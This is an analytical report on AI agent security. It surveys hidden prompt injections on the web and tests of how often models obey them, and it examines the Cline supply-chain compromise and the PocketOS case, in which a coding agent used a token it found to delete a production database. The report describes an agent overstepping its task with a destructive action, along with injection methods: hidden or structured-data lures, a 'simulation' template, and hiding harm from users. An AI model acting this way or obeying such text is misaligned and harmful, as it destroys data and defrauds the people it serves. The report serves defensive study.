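| Identifying bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain phrase in your reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | Recommend this page, or rank this job applicant first |
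| Extracting secrets | 13 | Reveal the system's instructions or passwords |

The paper classifies disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two overlap. One site owner, for example, combines the request for random numbers with a warning against training on the site. Spoiling a scraper's data is a way to deter it, so the true number of deterrents is probably higher than the total in the defensive categories. The bot-identifying instructions often appear in job adverts and sign-up forms, where an automated applicant reveals itself by obeying them.

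Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who post their own material, such as job adverts, on a platform. Only 220 instructions (under 2%) were in comments and similar user contributions, but these matter more than their number suggests because a comment lets an attacker plant instructions on someone else's trusted site. The instructions also tend to stay up for a long time. The Internet Archive had saved some of the pages a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained an instruction at that time.

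### Google's scan, Forcepoint's examples and reports of criminal tools

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for hidden instructions and published its results in April 2026. It looked for familiar phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and then had people check the findings. Google found pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and site owners trying to drive bots away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The number of passages in Google's malicious category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

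Google gave no starting figure for the 32% rise, so it could mean a few dozen more pages or several thousand. Google described the malicious attempts as unsophisticated. It found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025, and it thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work. It still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more capable and criminals can automate more of the work.

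In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in which Sewani describes live pages containing instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, delete files, open a site's administration page or hand over a secret key. Sewani calls the PayPal instruction "weaponized", and its exact amount and step-by-step directions look like an attempt at theft. Other examples are less threatening. One page's owner forbids AI systems to discuss the page and suggests a poem about corn instead, and another wants credit for his work and repeated mentions of cows. The request for a secret key includes an order not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so that instruction may be part of a game. Sewani does not name anyone who lost money or data.

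Eight pages in a million is a very low rate of hidden instructions, although the figure predates the increase Google reported. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* nevertheless presents the two reports as evidence that hidden instructions for agents are becoming common on the open web.

By August, the concern had shifted to organised crime. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing injection tools to target AI agents. Ready-made tools would matter because most of the hidden instructions now on the web are crude, and a tool could help someone with little skill write better ones. However, developing these tools is an earlier stage than using them to steal.

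### How often models obey text that is already on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions the team had found. They drew 100 different instructions at random, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. A person read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

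The format of the page strongly affected how often models obeyed hidden instructions. When the team stripped a page down to plain text, models obeyed in 3.9% of trials. The rate was 1.1% when the team kept the page's HTML code, 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and 0.2% for the server's complete raw response. On plain text, small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, obeyed most often, in 8% of trials.

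This is probably because removing a page's formatting also removes the signs that text was hidden. A model reading the page's code can detect that a sentence is one pixel high or the same colour as the background, but in plain text the sentence looks like any other. A vendor that strips formatting to save money on tokens may therefore be making its assistant more likely to obey hidden instructions.

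Keeping the structure seems to reduce how often models obey hidden instructions, even after accounting for failed trials. HTML pages and raw responses are long, and models failed to produce a usable answer in 20% and 26% of those trials, respectively, which left fewer trials in which they could obey. But leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had an equally low rate with few failures (3.5%).

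In six trials the model warned that the page contained a malicious instruction and then followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These percentages describe summaries only. The models had no tools, so nobody tested whether a model that would obey an instruction to print random numbers would also obey one to send a file or a payment. Most of the instructions in the sample were probably also crude, since most of those on the web are.

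### Sites built to make agents pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes instructions with a much clearer criminal purpose. The security company found a website posing as documentation for programming software. Its operators had filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly when a programmer or their agent looked up an error. According to hidden text on the page, the fix was to buy a $3 developer licence, by card or by sending a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether. A buyer who paid in ether received a fake licence key. The operators also had ten code repositories on GitHub linking to similar sites.

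The hidden text appeared twice, once in a block placed far off-screen and once in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents give structured data more weight than ordinary page text. The request was also harder to recognise as an attack than a sudden demand for money, because the purchase would look like the next step to an agent trying to fix an error.

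Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and ran it with 26 models in a sealed test environment with no real money. Four models paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama models. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the worst case, but a limit might not have helped much. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspects the operators chose sums of $1 to $5 to stay below fraud alerts and the limits people usually set for agents.

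A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and carried hidden text claiming to be the genuine address. Zscaler asked the models which sites they would trust. None trusted the fake when they could compare it with the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the official site was missing but other sources were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. As with the data voids that the Pravda network fills, models are most likely to accept a false page when they have nothing reliable to compare it with.

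Zscaler says the two tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". They show that some models would pay, but the payments were simulated. Zscaler also checked the operators' cryptocurrency wallet for real payments. The wallet had received money, but nothing that matches an agent buying a licence. The amounts were larger than the site asked for, so Zscaler thinks the operators may have used the same wallet for earlier scams.

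Someone may still have paid, because the site also took cards, and card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet. The site showed human visitors the same offer, so even a matching payment could have come from a deceived programmer rather than an AI agent. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless says that the campaigns caused financial losses. The evidence supports a real fraud attempt and four successful laboratory tests, but no confirmed loss.

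### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against agents based on 13 models, and the organisers counted 8,648 successes, or 3.2%.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline. In most scenarios, the attacker had to both cause the harm and keep any mention of it out of the agent's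 final reply.

Every model was vulnerable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 8.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on tool-using agents, the kind closest to the coffee-machine firm's assistant, succeeded more often (4.8%) than attacks on agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

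Anthropic, whose Claude models did best, proposed the competition, and several of its staff are among the paper's many authors. But favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, because contestants saw only randomised names for the models and most models faced a similar number of attackers. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in ten models and left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they later reran a collection of successful attacks, Kimi K2 resisted slightly better with reasoning than without it.

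Attack success rates are lower when the agent must also conceal the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the concealment requirement. The other half would still harm a small firm. If an agent sends customer records to a stranger and then mentions it, the firm learns of the leak sooner, but the stranger still has the records.

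Other features of the competition favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen for attacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to an attack in a single exchange.

However, these rates may understate how often a skilled attacker's best effort would succeed, because they include beginners' attempts, early drafts and wild guesses. Contestants could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging, and unsubmitted attempts count as failures. Counting only the 67,634 submissions raises the success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was only 0.5%, but contestants still succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

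### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The 3.9%, 15% (4 models out of 26) and 0.5% figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that scam websites are the most dangerous.

| Test | Where the instructions came from | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | A random sample of text found on websites | A summary that followed the instruction | 0.2% to 3.9% of trials, depending on format; 8% for small models on plain text |
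| Zscaler's payment test | One website built to make agents pay | A simulated payment | 4 of 26 models |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Contestants revising their text until it worked | A harmful action, usually concealed from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

Khodayari and colleagues measured how models handle text that mostly wasn't written with a particular victim in mind. Much of it targets crawlers, and its writers couldn't see whether it worked. The result is useful to a firm that wants to know what might happen when its assistant comes across a stray instruction.

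Zscaler's lure was much better suited to its target, but its 15% figure is a share of the models tested. Zscaler reports only one verdict for each model, so its result can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would pay every time or one time in ten. Attacks on the same model succeeded in 8.5% of attempts in the competition, which doesn't conflict with Zscaler's result. The 15% figure also doesn't mean that 15% of agents in use would pay, because some models have far more users than others.

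The competition most closely resembles an attack by a determined person who has picked a target, but its success rates depend on who entered. If twice as many beginners had taken part, the rates would probably have been lower, even though the agents would have been no safer.

The models also change quickly. In the rerun of successful attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are higher than the competition's because the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked on some model. None of the three tests covers a page that states something false, such as a wrong bank account, but contains no instructions.

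### What repetition does to a small percentage

An assistant that reads a public mailbox gives attackers many chances, so even a 1% success rate can make an eventual success likely. If each encounter has a probability *p* of success and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1%, the chance of resisting 100 attacks in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

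| Success rate per encounter | After 10 encounters | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An encounter here means reading an attack, and most pages contain none. Suppose the coffee-machine firm's assistant reads 200 random web pages a day. At 8 pages per million, it would meet one planted instruction about every 20 months, and 100 encounters would take about 170 years. Following most of those instructions would only mean producing something like random numbers. Real browsing isn't random, and sites such as the payment trap Zscaler described use search rankings to attract visitors. Even so, stray web text alone is unlikely to produce 100 encounters, whereas an attacker targeting the firm can send it 100 emails in an afternoon.

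The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, and relaxing it can move the answer in either direction.

Whether an attack works depends heavily on its wording. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude models, at least half worked again, although only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts on those models had succeeded. In the extreme case where 1% of texts always work and the rest never do, a hundred different texts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, but a hundred copies of one text would give only 1%. Nearly all the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found come from 54 templates, so an assistant browsing the web would mostly encounter copies.

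Averaging over several systems causes a similar error. Suppose half of all firms use an assistant that never obeys hidden instructions and the other half use one that obeys them 2% of the time. The average is 1%, but after 100 encounters the first group is safe, while each firm in the second has an 87% chance of at least one successful attack. For a firm picked at random the chance is about 43%, well below the 63% that a uniform 1% rate would give, and the firm's risk depends mainly on which product it uses.

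The risk rises when attackers learn from their failures. In the competition, successes against two of the models rose sharply around the time contestants discovered reusable templates. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A real attacker usually can't see how a stranger's assistant responds, but can buy the same product and practise on it. The first email the firm receives might then have far more than a 1% chance of succeeding. Practising on a difficult model can also help against others, since the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

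The vendor can also change an attack's chance of success between one encounter and the next. If many firms rent the same assistant, a malicious email that works against one will probably work against others, so they could all suffer losses at the same time. Once the vendor notices and blocks that email, its chance of success drops for every customer, including those who never knew about it.

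## A GitHub issue that led to a compromised release of the coding tool Cline

An attack on a supplier's AI system can harm customers who never use that system. On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent that programmers run on their own computers. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line program also got OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent they hadn't asked for. This was a software supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. It probably began three weeks earlier with a prompt injection in what looked like a bug report.

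### The assistant that sorted bug reports

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss software. Users can open an "issue" there, which is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On 21 December 2025 the developers added an automated job that passed each new issue to Anthropic's Claude for a first response. Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), confirms that any GitHub user could set off the job and that Claude could run commands on the machine running the job.

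The job copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, which exposed Claude to indirect prompt injection. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which is the ability to run any command.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. In *Clinejection* (2026) he describes testing it on a copy of Cline's repository (the project's store of code). The job used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition. The model still ran Khan's planted command in every test, though he doesn't say how many he did. One likely reason is that his text presented installing outside software as routine preparation, which coding agents normally do.

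### How a job without publishing rights could affect a release

The sorting job could read Cline's code and reply to issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no publishing credentials. Those credentials belonged to other jobs, which built and released test versions every night.

But the jobs shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to avoid downloading them again. On GitHub, any job running on a project's main branch could write to that cache, even if it didn't need to. As Willison (2026) explains, Cline's sorting and nightly release jobs kept their third-party components there under the same label. Someone who controlled the sorting job could therefore replace the genuine components with altered ones. That night, the release job would load and run the altered files with its own, much greater access. Those files could then send the job's credentials to the attacker.

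Cline's credentials for publishing test versions could also be used to publish the real product. Khan points out that the two stores carrying Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher. npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, ties it to the package, and Cline used one package for both nightly and ordinary versions of its command-line program.

### From the first report to the withdrawal

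The table combines Khan's and Rizwan's accounts with the official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). It also draws on two outside investigations, Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, and Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting job |
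| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; three later attempts to reach Cline bring only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue containing injected instructions on Cline's real repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the sorting job within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
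| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan they hold working Cline credentials; Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 11:26 GMT | The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, appears on npm |
| 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring system flags it |
| 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 19:30 | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns people not to use it |

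Cline's reply of 11 February was wrong. Its staff had replaced the credentials for the two extension stores, but on npm they deleted the wrong access token and left the exposed one working. The management page they then checked didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. Cline had been running without the sorting job for eight days by the time of the unauthorised release of version 2.3.0, which required a working token but no AI.

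Likhith puts the downloads of version 2.3.0 at about 4,000. That is roughly Cline's ordinary traffic, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report of around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. People and machines were already downloading Cline, so the attacker didn't have to lure anybody. Some downloads come from automated build systems, which may fetch the same package repeatedly, so the number of people affected is unknown and could be well below 4,000.

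### What Khan demonstrated and what somebody else did

Khan demonstrated only the first step, getting Claude to run outside code, and only on his own copy. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's published settings and his experience using the same cache technique in other projects. He took no credentials and published nothing to npm.

The prompt injection came on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's blog post made the flaw public. Bargury recovered the deleted issue that contained it from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name imitating GitHub's own automation service had opened the issue. The wording closely followed Khan's tests, which anyone could have read since 2 January because his copy of the repository was public. Khan's post therefore didn't give the attacker the idea, though his visible tests probably did. Some reports give the impression that his disclosure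 caused the break-in. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for instance, describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan made it public, but that is the date of the compromised release.

The middle steps of the attack are inferred. Khan recognised that the nightly jobs had failed in a way typical of a cache-altering tool he had released himself, but he couldn't tell how the intruder had got in. The attacker's script has disappeared, and no public evidence shows the token leaving Cline's systems or proves that the person who opened the issue also published the release. The Hacker News (2026) presents Khan's attack sequence as exactly what happened, which goes further than the evidence. His sequence is still the best explanation available, because the issue, the failures and the anonymous email fit together and nobody has suggested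 another source for the token.

The motive is harder to establish. Bargury is highly confident that the account belonged to a bug hunter, partly because it had just probed a test repository where the software company New Relic invited such attempts. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, written for the security company Endor Labs, Plate (2026) thinks the release looked more like a prank than a serious attack. A harmless payload fits either theory, although bug hunters normally stop well short of installing software on strangers' computers.

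### What the release did to users' computers

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous version in its version number and one added line, a script that ran automatically after installation and fetched OpenClaw. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical, so users would have noticed nothing odd when they ran it.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the addition was. Likhith warned that OpenClaw installs a background service that survives a restart and gives an attacker lasting access. Plate found that the release neither installed nor started that service. OpenClaw's instructions support Plate, because they list setting up the service as a separate step for the user after installation. OpenClaw therefore probably sat unused on most machines. But the script did run on some computers. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw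 installations that day.

Rizwan says that no malicious code reached users and that nobody accessed their data. Cline's comparison of the package files supports the first claim. The second is a reasonable inference from that comparison, but the checks he describes cover Cline's releases and source code, not its users' machines.

The advisory rates the incident's severity as low, which reflects how little damage the release did. Bargury objects that "this is as high as it gets", since whoever held the token could just as easily have published a version that stole passwords.

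Updating Cline didn't remove OpenClaw, so the advisory tells affected users to uninstall it separately. Plate didn't think they needed to change their passwords as well. The advisory was not added to GitHub's reviewed database until 19 February, two days after the release, so a small team relying on that database would have received the warning late.

### How a supplier's fault reached teams that only updated a tool

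Suppose the coffee-machine firm pays a freelance programmer to maintain its online shop, and she uses Cline's command-line program. The unauthorised version was the current release from 11:26 until 19:23 GMT on a Tuesday, which covers most of a British working day. If she updated Cline after lunch that day, the update would install OpenClaw on the laptop that holds the shop's administrator password.

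The firm has no agent that reads GitHub issues, and the malicious text never reached its mailbox. Limits on its own support assistant, such as the £20 cap on refunds, would have made no difference. The owner may not know that the freelancer uses Cline. If the payload had been more harmful, the firm could have lost control of its shop because of a setting in another company's bug-sorting job.

She would not have been affected if she had used the Cline extension for her code editor. Rizwan reports that Cline checked every extension release from the period and found that it had authorised them all. That was partly luck, because Khan's analysis shows that the flaw also exposed the extension's publishing credentials, and the anonymous emailer claimed to have one of them. If the claim was true, somebody may have been able to publish to part of the extension's audience for several days before Cline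 replaced that credential on 9 February. Khan cites 5 million installs for Cline as a whole.

None of these accounts names a customer who lost money or data.

### Controls that would have broken the chain

Most of the controls that would have stopped the attack have nothing to do with AI. The exception is Khan's advice to let the sorting job read files and reply to issues but not run commands. He also advises keeping shared caches out of any job that holds publishing credentials, and giving nightly versions a separate package and credential. Cline could have done all of this in January, because Khan's report arrived 27 days before the malicious issue. Even after the theft, Cline could have prevented the release by testing whether the old npm token still worked. Cline has since removed the sorting job and the caches, and now requires staff to test that cancelled credentials no longer work.

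Cline had also set up trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts a release from the project's own automated build, using a credential that expires quickly, and attaches a signed record of which code and build produced it. But Plate found that Cline had apparently left the older method, publishing with a long-lived token, switched on. Version 2.3.0 was published through the older method and had no signed record, which is one reason the monitoring companies noticed it. Trusted publishing wouldn't have been enough by itself, because an intruder who could still run code inside the release job might have published from there, and the malicious version would then have carried a genuine record.

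Users had fewer options, but waiting briefly before installing new versions would have protected them. Package managers, the programs that fetch and install software components, can ignore any version younger than a chosen age. Willison (2026) lists several with this setting, including npm from version 11.10.0, released the same month as the Cline incident. A one-day delay on the freelancer's laptop would have skipped version 2.3.0. StepSecurity's system flagged that version after 14 minutes, so a delay can work without other users being harmed first. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists five other compromised packages that were available for between 30 minutes and just under a day. It also cites a Datadog finding that 54% of JavaScript applications install at least one component within a day of its release. However, a delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it fails against a malicious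 version that goes unnoticed for longer than the delay.

Blocking installation scripts would also have stopped OpenClaw from being installed. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would no longer run these scripts unless the user allows them. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that this version was released on 8 July, almost five months after the incident. Robert notes that pnpm, a rival package manager, made the same change in January 2025. With scripts off, the freelancer would still have received version 2.3.0, but the added line would have done nothing. An attacker who expects scripts to be blocked can put the harmful code in the program itself, where it runs the next time she starts Cline.

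## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a small company's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working on a task in a test system, and no attacker was involved. As far as PocketOS could tell, it also deleted every recent backup. This did far more damage than the unauthorised version of Cline, whose publisher seems to have left users' own files alone. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data about two days later, although some reports still describe the loss as permanent.

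### From a login problem to an empty database

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway. Press reports confused these companies' roles. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor as Railway's product, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says Anthropic operates it. The difference matters because each supplier controlled a different safeguard.

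The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. When it found login credentials that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem instead of reporting it, and deleted a volume (a unit of storage rented from Railway).

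To do that, the agent needed permission. It found an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent Railway one request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one customers used, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

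On this account, the case fits the definition of a rogue agent, because nobody had asked for a deletion and nobody has suggested that an outsider's text steered the agent. But Crane's post doesn't include the agent's full log, so others can't check everything that was in its context.

### A Saturday without bookings

PocketOS's customers use its software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old and lacked every booking and customer account created since.

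Crane spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a card payment company. Stripe was also still billing firms that had joined PocketOS within the past three months, although their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected that to take weeks to sort out. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that he also contacted lawyers. He calls both PocketOS and its customers small businesses, but does not give staff numbers, name any rental firm or estimate the cost of the damage.

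Mallett and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both report a 30-hour outage. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, which he wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, so the full outage may have been shorter than 30 hours, though the recent data stayed missing for longer.

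### The recovery, and what the suppliers said

On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Those 30 minutes started at that contact, not at the deletion. Crane says he alerted Cooper and a colleague publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

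Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says "apparently in full", and the evidence supports little more than that, because only the two companies can confirm the recovery. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) treats the three months of records as permanently lost, which is now out of date.

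Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, and an old part of Railway's interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway has since added the delay there. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its article includes no reply from either. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from them that week. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but that he had thought PocketOS was protected.

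### Four causes, changed one at a time

Crane holds Railway more responsible than Cursor, while Railway stresses the role of the agent and the token. It is easier to judge their dispute by changing one cause at a time and asking whether PocketOS would still have lost its data.

The first change is to the agent's behaviour. If it had reported the mismatched credentials and waited, PocketOS would have lost nothing that day. But PocketOS had little control over what the agent did. It was using what Crane calls the best model on sale, and the written safety rules in its project settings couldn't force the model to obey them. By Crane's account, a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands even though its user had told it not to run any.

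Even if the agent had behaved better, the other faults would still have been there for the next mistake, and people make the same mistake too. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) posted *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's user forum. The user had deleted the wrong volume, which contained production data, through the same interface while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The post doesn't mention an agent.

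Cursor's own controls might have caught the command before it ran. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and a company blog that recommends human approval for privileged operations. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval. This is a serious gap in his account because, if it had, requiring approval could have been enough to prevent the loss, as long as somebody read the request before accepting it.

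Crane and Railway disagree most directly about the token. Crane says that every Railway token is effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or project environment, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The process evidently confused others too. In the discussion of *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum's post about the incident on Railway's forum, someone wished for "scoped API keys".

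A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS wanted this token to manage web domains, which presumably belonged to the live service, and none of the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restricts them to one kind of action. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database. Crane's complaint is valid on this point, because only a token restricted to domain changes would reliably have prevented the loss.

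Some social media users said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". In practice, an agent that can read a programmer's files can use any working credential it finds there, whether or not anyone meant it to.

Railway's interface carried out the deletion as soon as it had checked the token. Having to type DELETE can slow down a hurried person, but an agent can type it too. Crane recognises this and asks for an approval step that the agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message. That would have saved the database if the person who received the message had refused. But automated scripts also delete storage for good reasons, and Abdelwahab says they rely on the interface acting at once.

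Railway chose to delay deletion instead. Its website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and now its programming interface does too. This might not have kept PocketOS online, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have undone it himself, so the delay alone would probably have reduced a lost weekend to a short interruption. It would not help a firm that notices a deletion only after the 48 hours have passed.

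Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools limits agents to a fixed set of actions, but an agent can still misuse one of them. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when he writes that this limit stops an agent from going rogue through the connection. The PocketOS agent also bypassed the connection, and another agent with a command line and a stray token could do the same.

The last cause was the location of the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A nightly copy stored elsewhere would not have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most a day of bookings instead of three months, as long as the agent couldn't also find a credential that let it delete the copy.

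A separate copy did exist. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up any, and that the agent's request made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. Crane didn't know about the copies and had no way to restore them himself, so he couldn't use them for two days.

Other customers can't count on the same rescue. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same help after a mistaken command wiped data belonging to a children's science education franchise. The customer was told that PocketOS had lost a whole volume, for which Railway keeps safeguards, and that a deletion inside a database was very different. But antjanlaban had also lost a whole volume, and was told the deletion was permanent despite asking specifically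 about snapshots. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the publicity may have helped him, though neither company says so.

Railway now documents an optional feature that archives a database's changes to a separate store, so that a customer can restore the database to a chosen moment. Railway also warns that restoring an ordinary backup removes any newer backups, which is easy to overlook in an emergency.

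### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly every published detail of what happened inside PocketOS comes from Crane. He wrote his post in anger, with customers in difficulty and lawyers already involved, and it is inconsistent in places. For example, he quotes Cooper's reply to his public alert but later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* uses the word "reportedly" and lists three press articles, but these retell Crane's post, so the entry doesn't add an independent account.

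Railway corroborates part of Crane's account. It confirms that a request with a valid token deleted a production volume, and that it later recovered the data. It also accepts that an agent sent the request, but it presumably learned this from PocketOS, since Abdelwahab says Railway's interface treated the request the same as one from any automated script. Still, Railway had good reason to challenge Crane's version and disputed only parts of it, such as the choice of tokens. The central facts are therefore fairly secure, but the agent's reasons remain uncertain.

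### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began with an obscenely worded rule against guessing, admitted that it had guessed anyway, and ended by listing the principles it had violated. Many of the headlines came from this answer, which Crane presents as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The model predicted that answer from its context, which would have included the commands it had run, the rules it had received and a question from an owner who had just lost his database. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation of that context, whatever led to the deletion. Any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence of why it acted, but Crane published none. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises readers to treat the details with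 caution, since some of them came from the chatbot itself.

Some of the confession can be checked against other evidence. Crane knows that nobody asked for the deletion, and Railway confirms that it took place. The agent's log would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation. But the agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and a log of commands cannot confirm what a model assumed. Jacobs nevertheless writes that the agent's account "made clear" that it had assumed the wrong environment.

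That explanation is plausible, but the model may equally have produced the request without distinguishing between staging and production at all. Clearer labels on production storage might help an agent that confuses the two environments, but would do little for one that never takes the environment into account.

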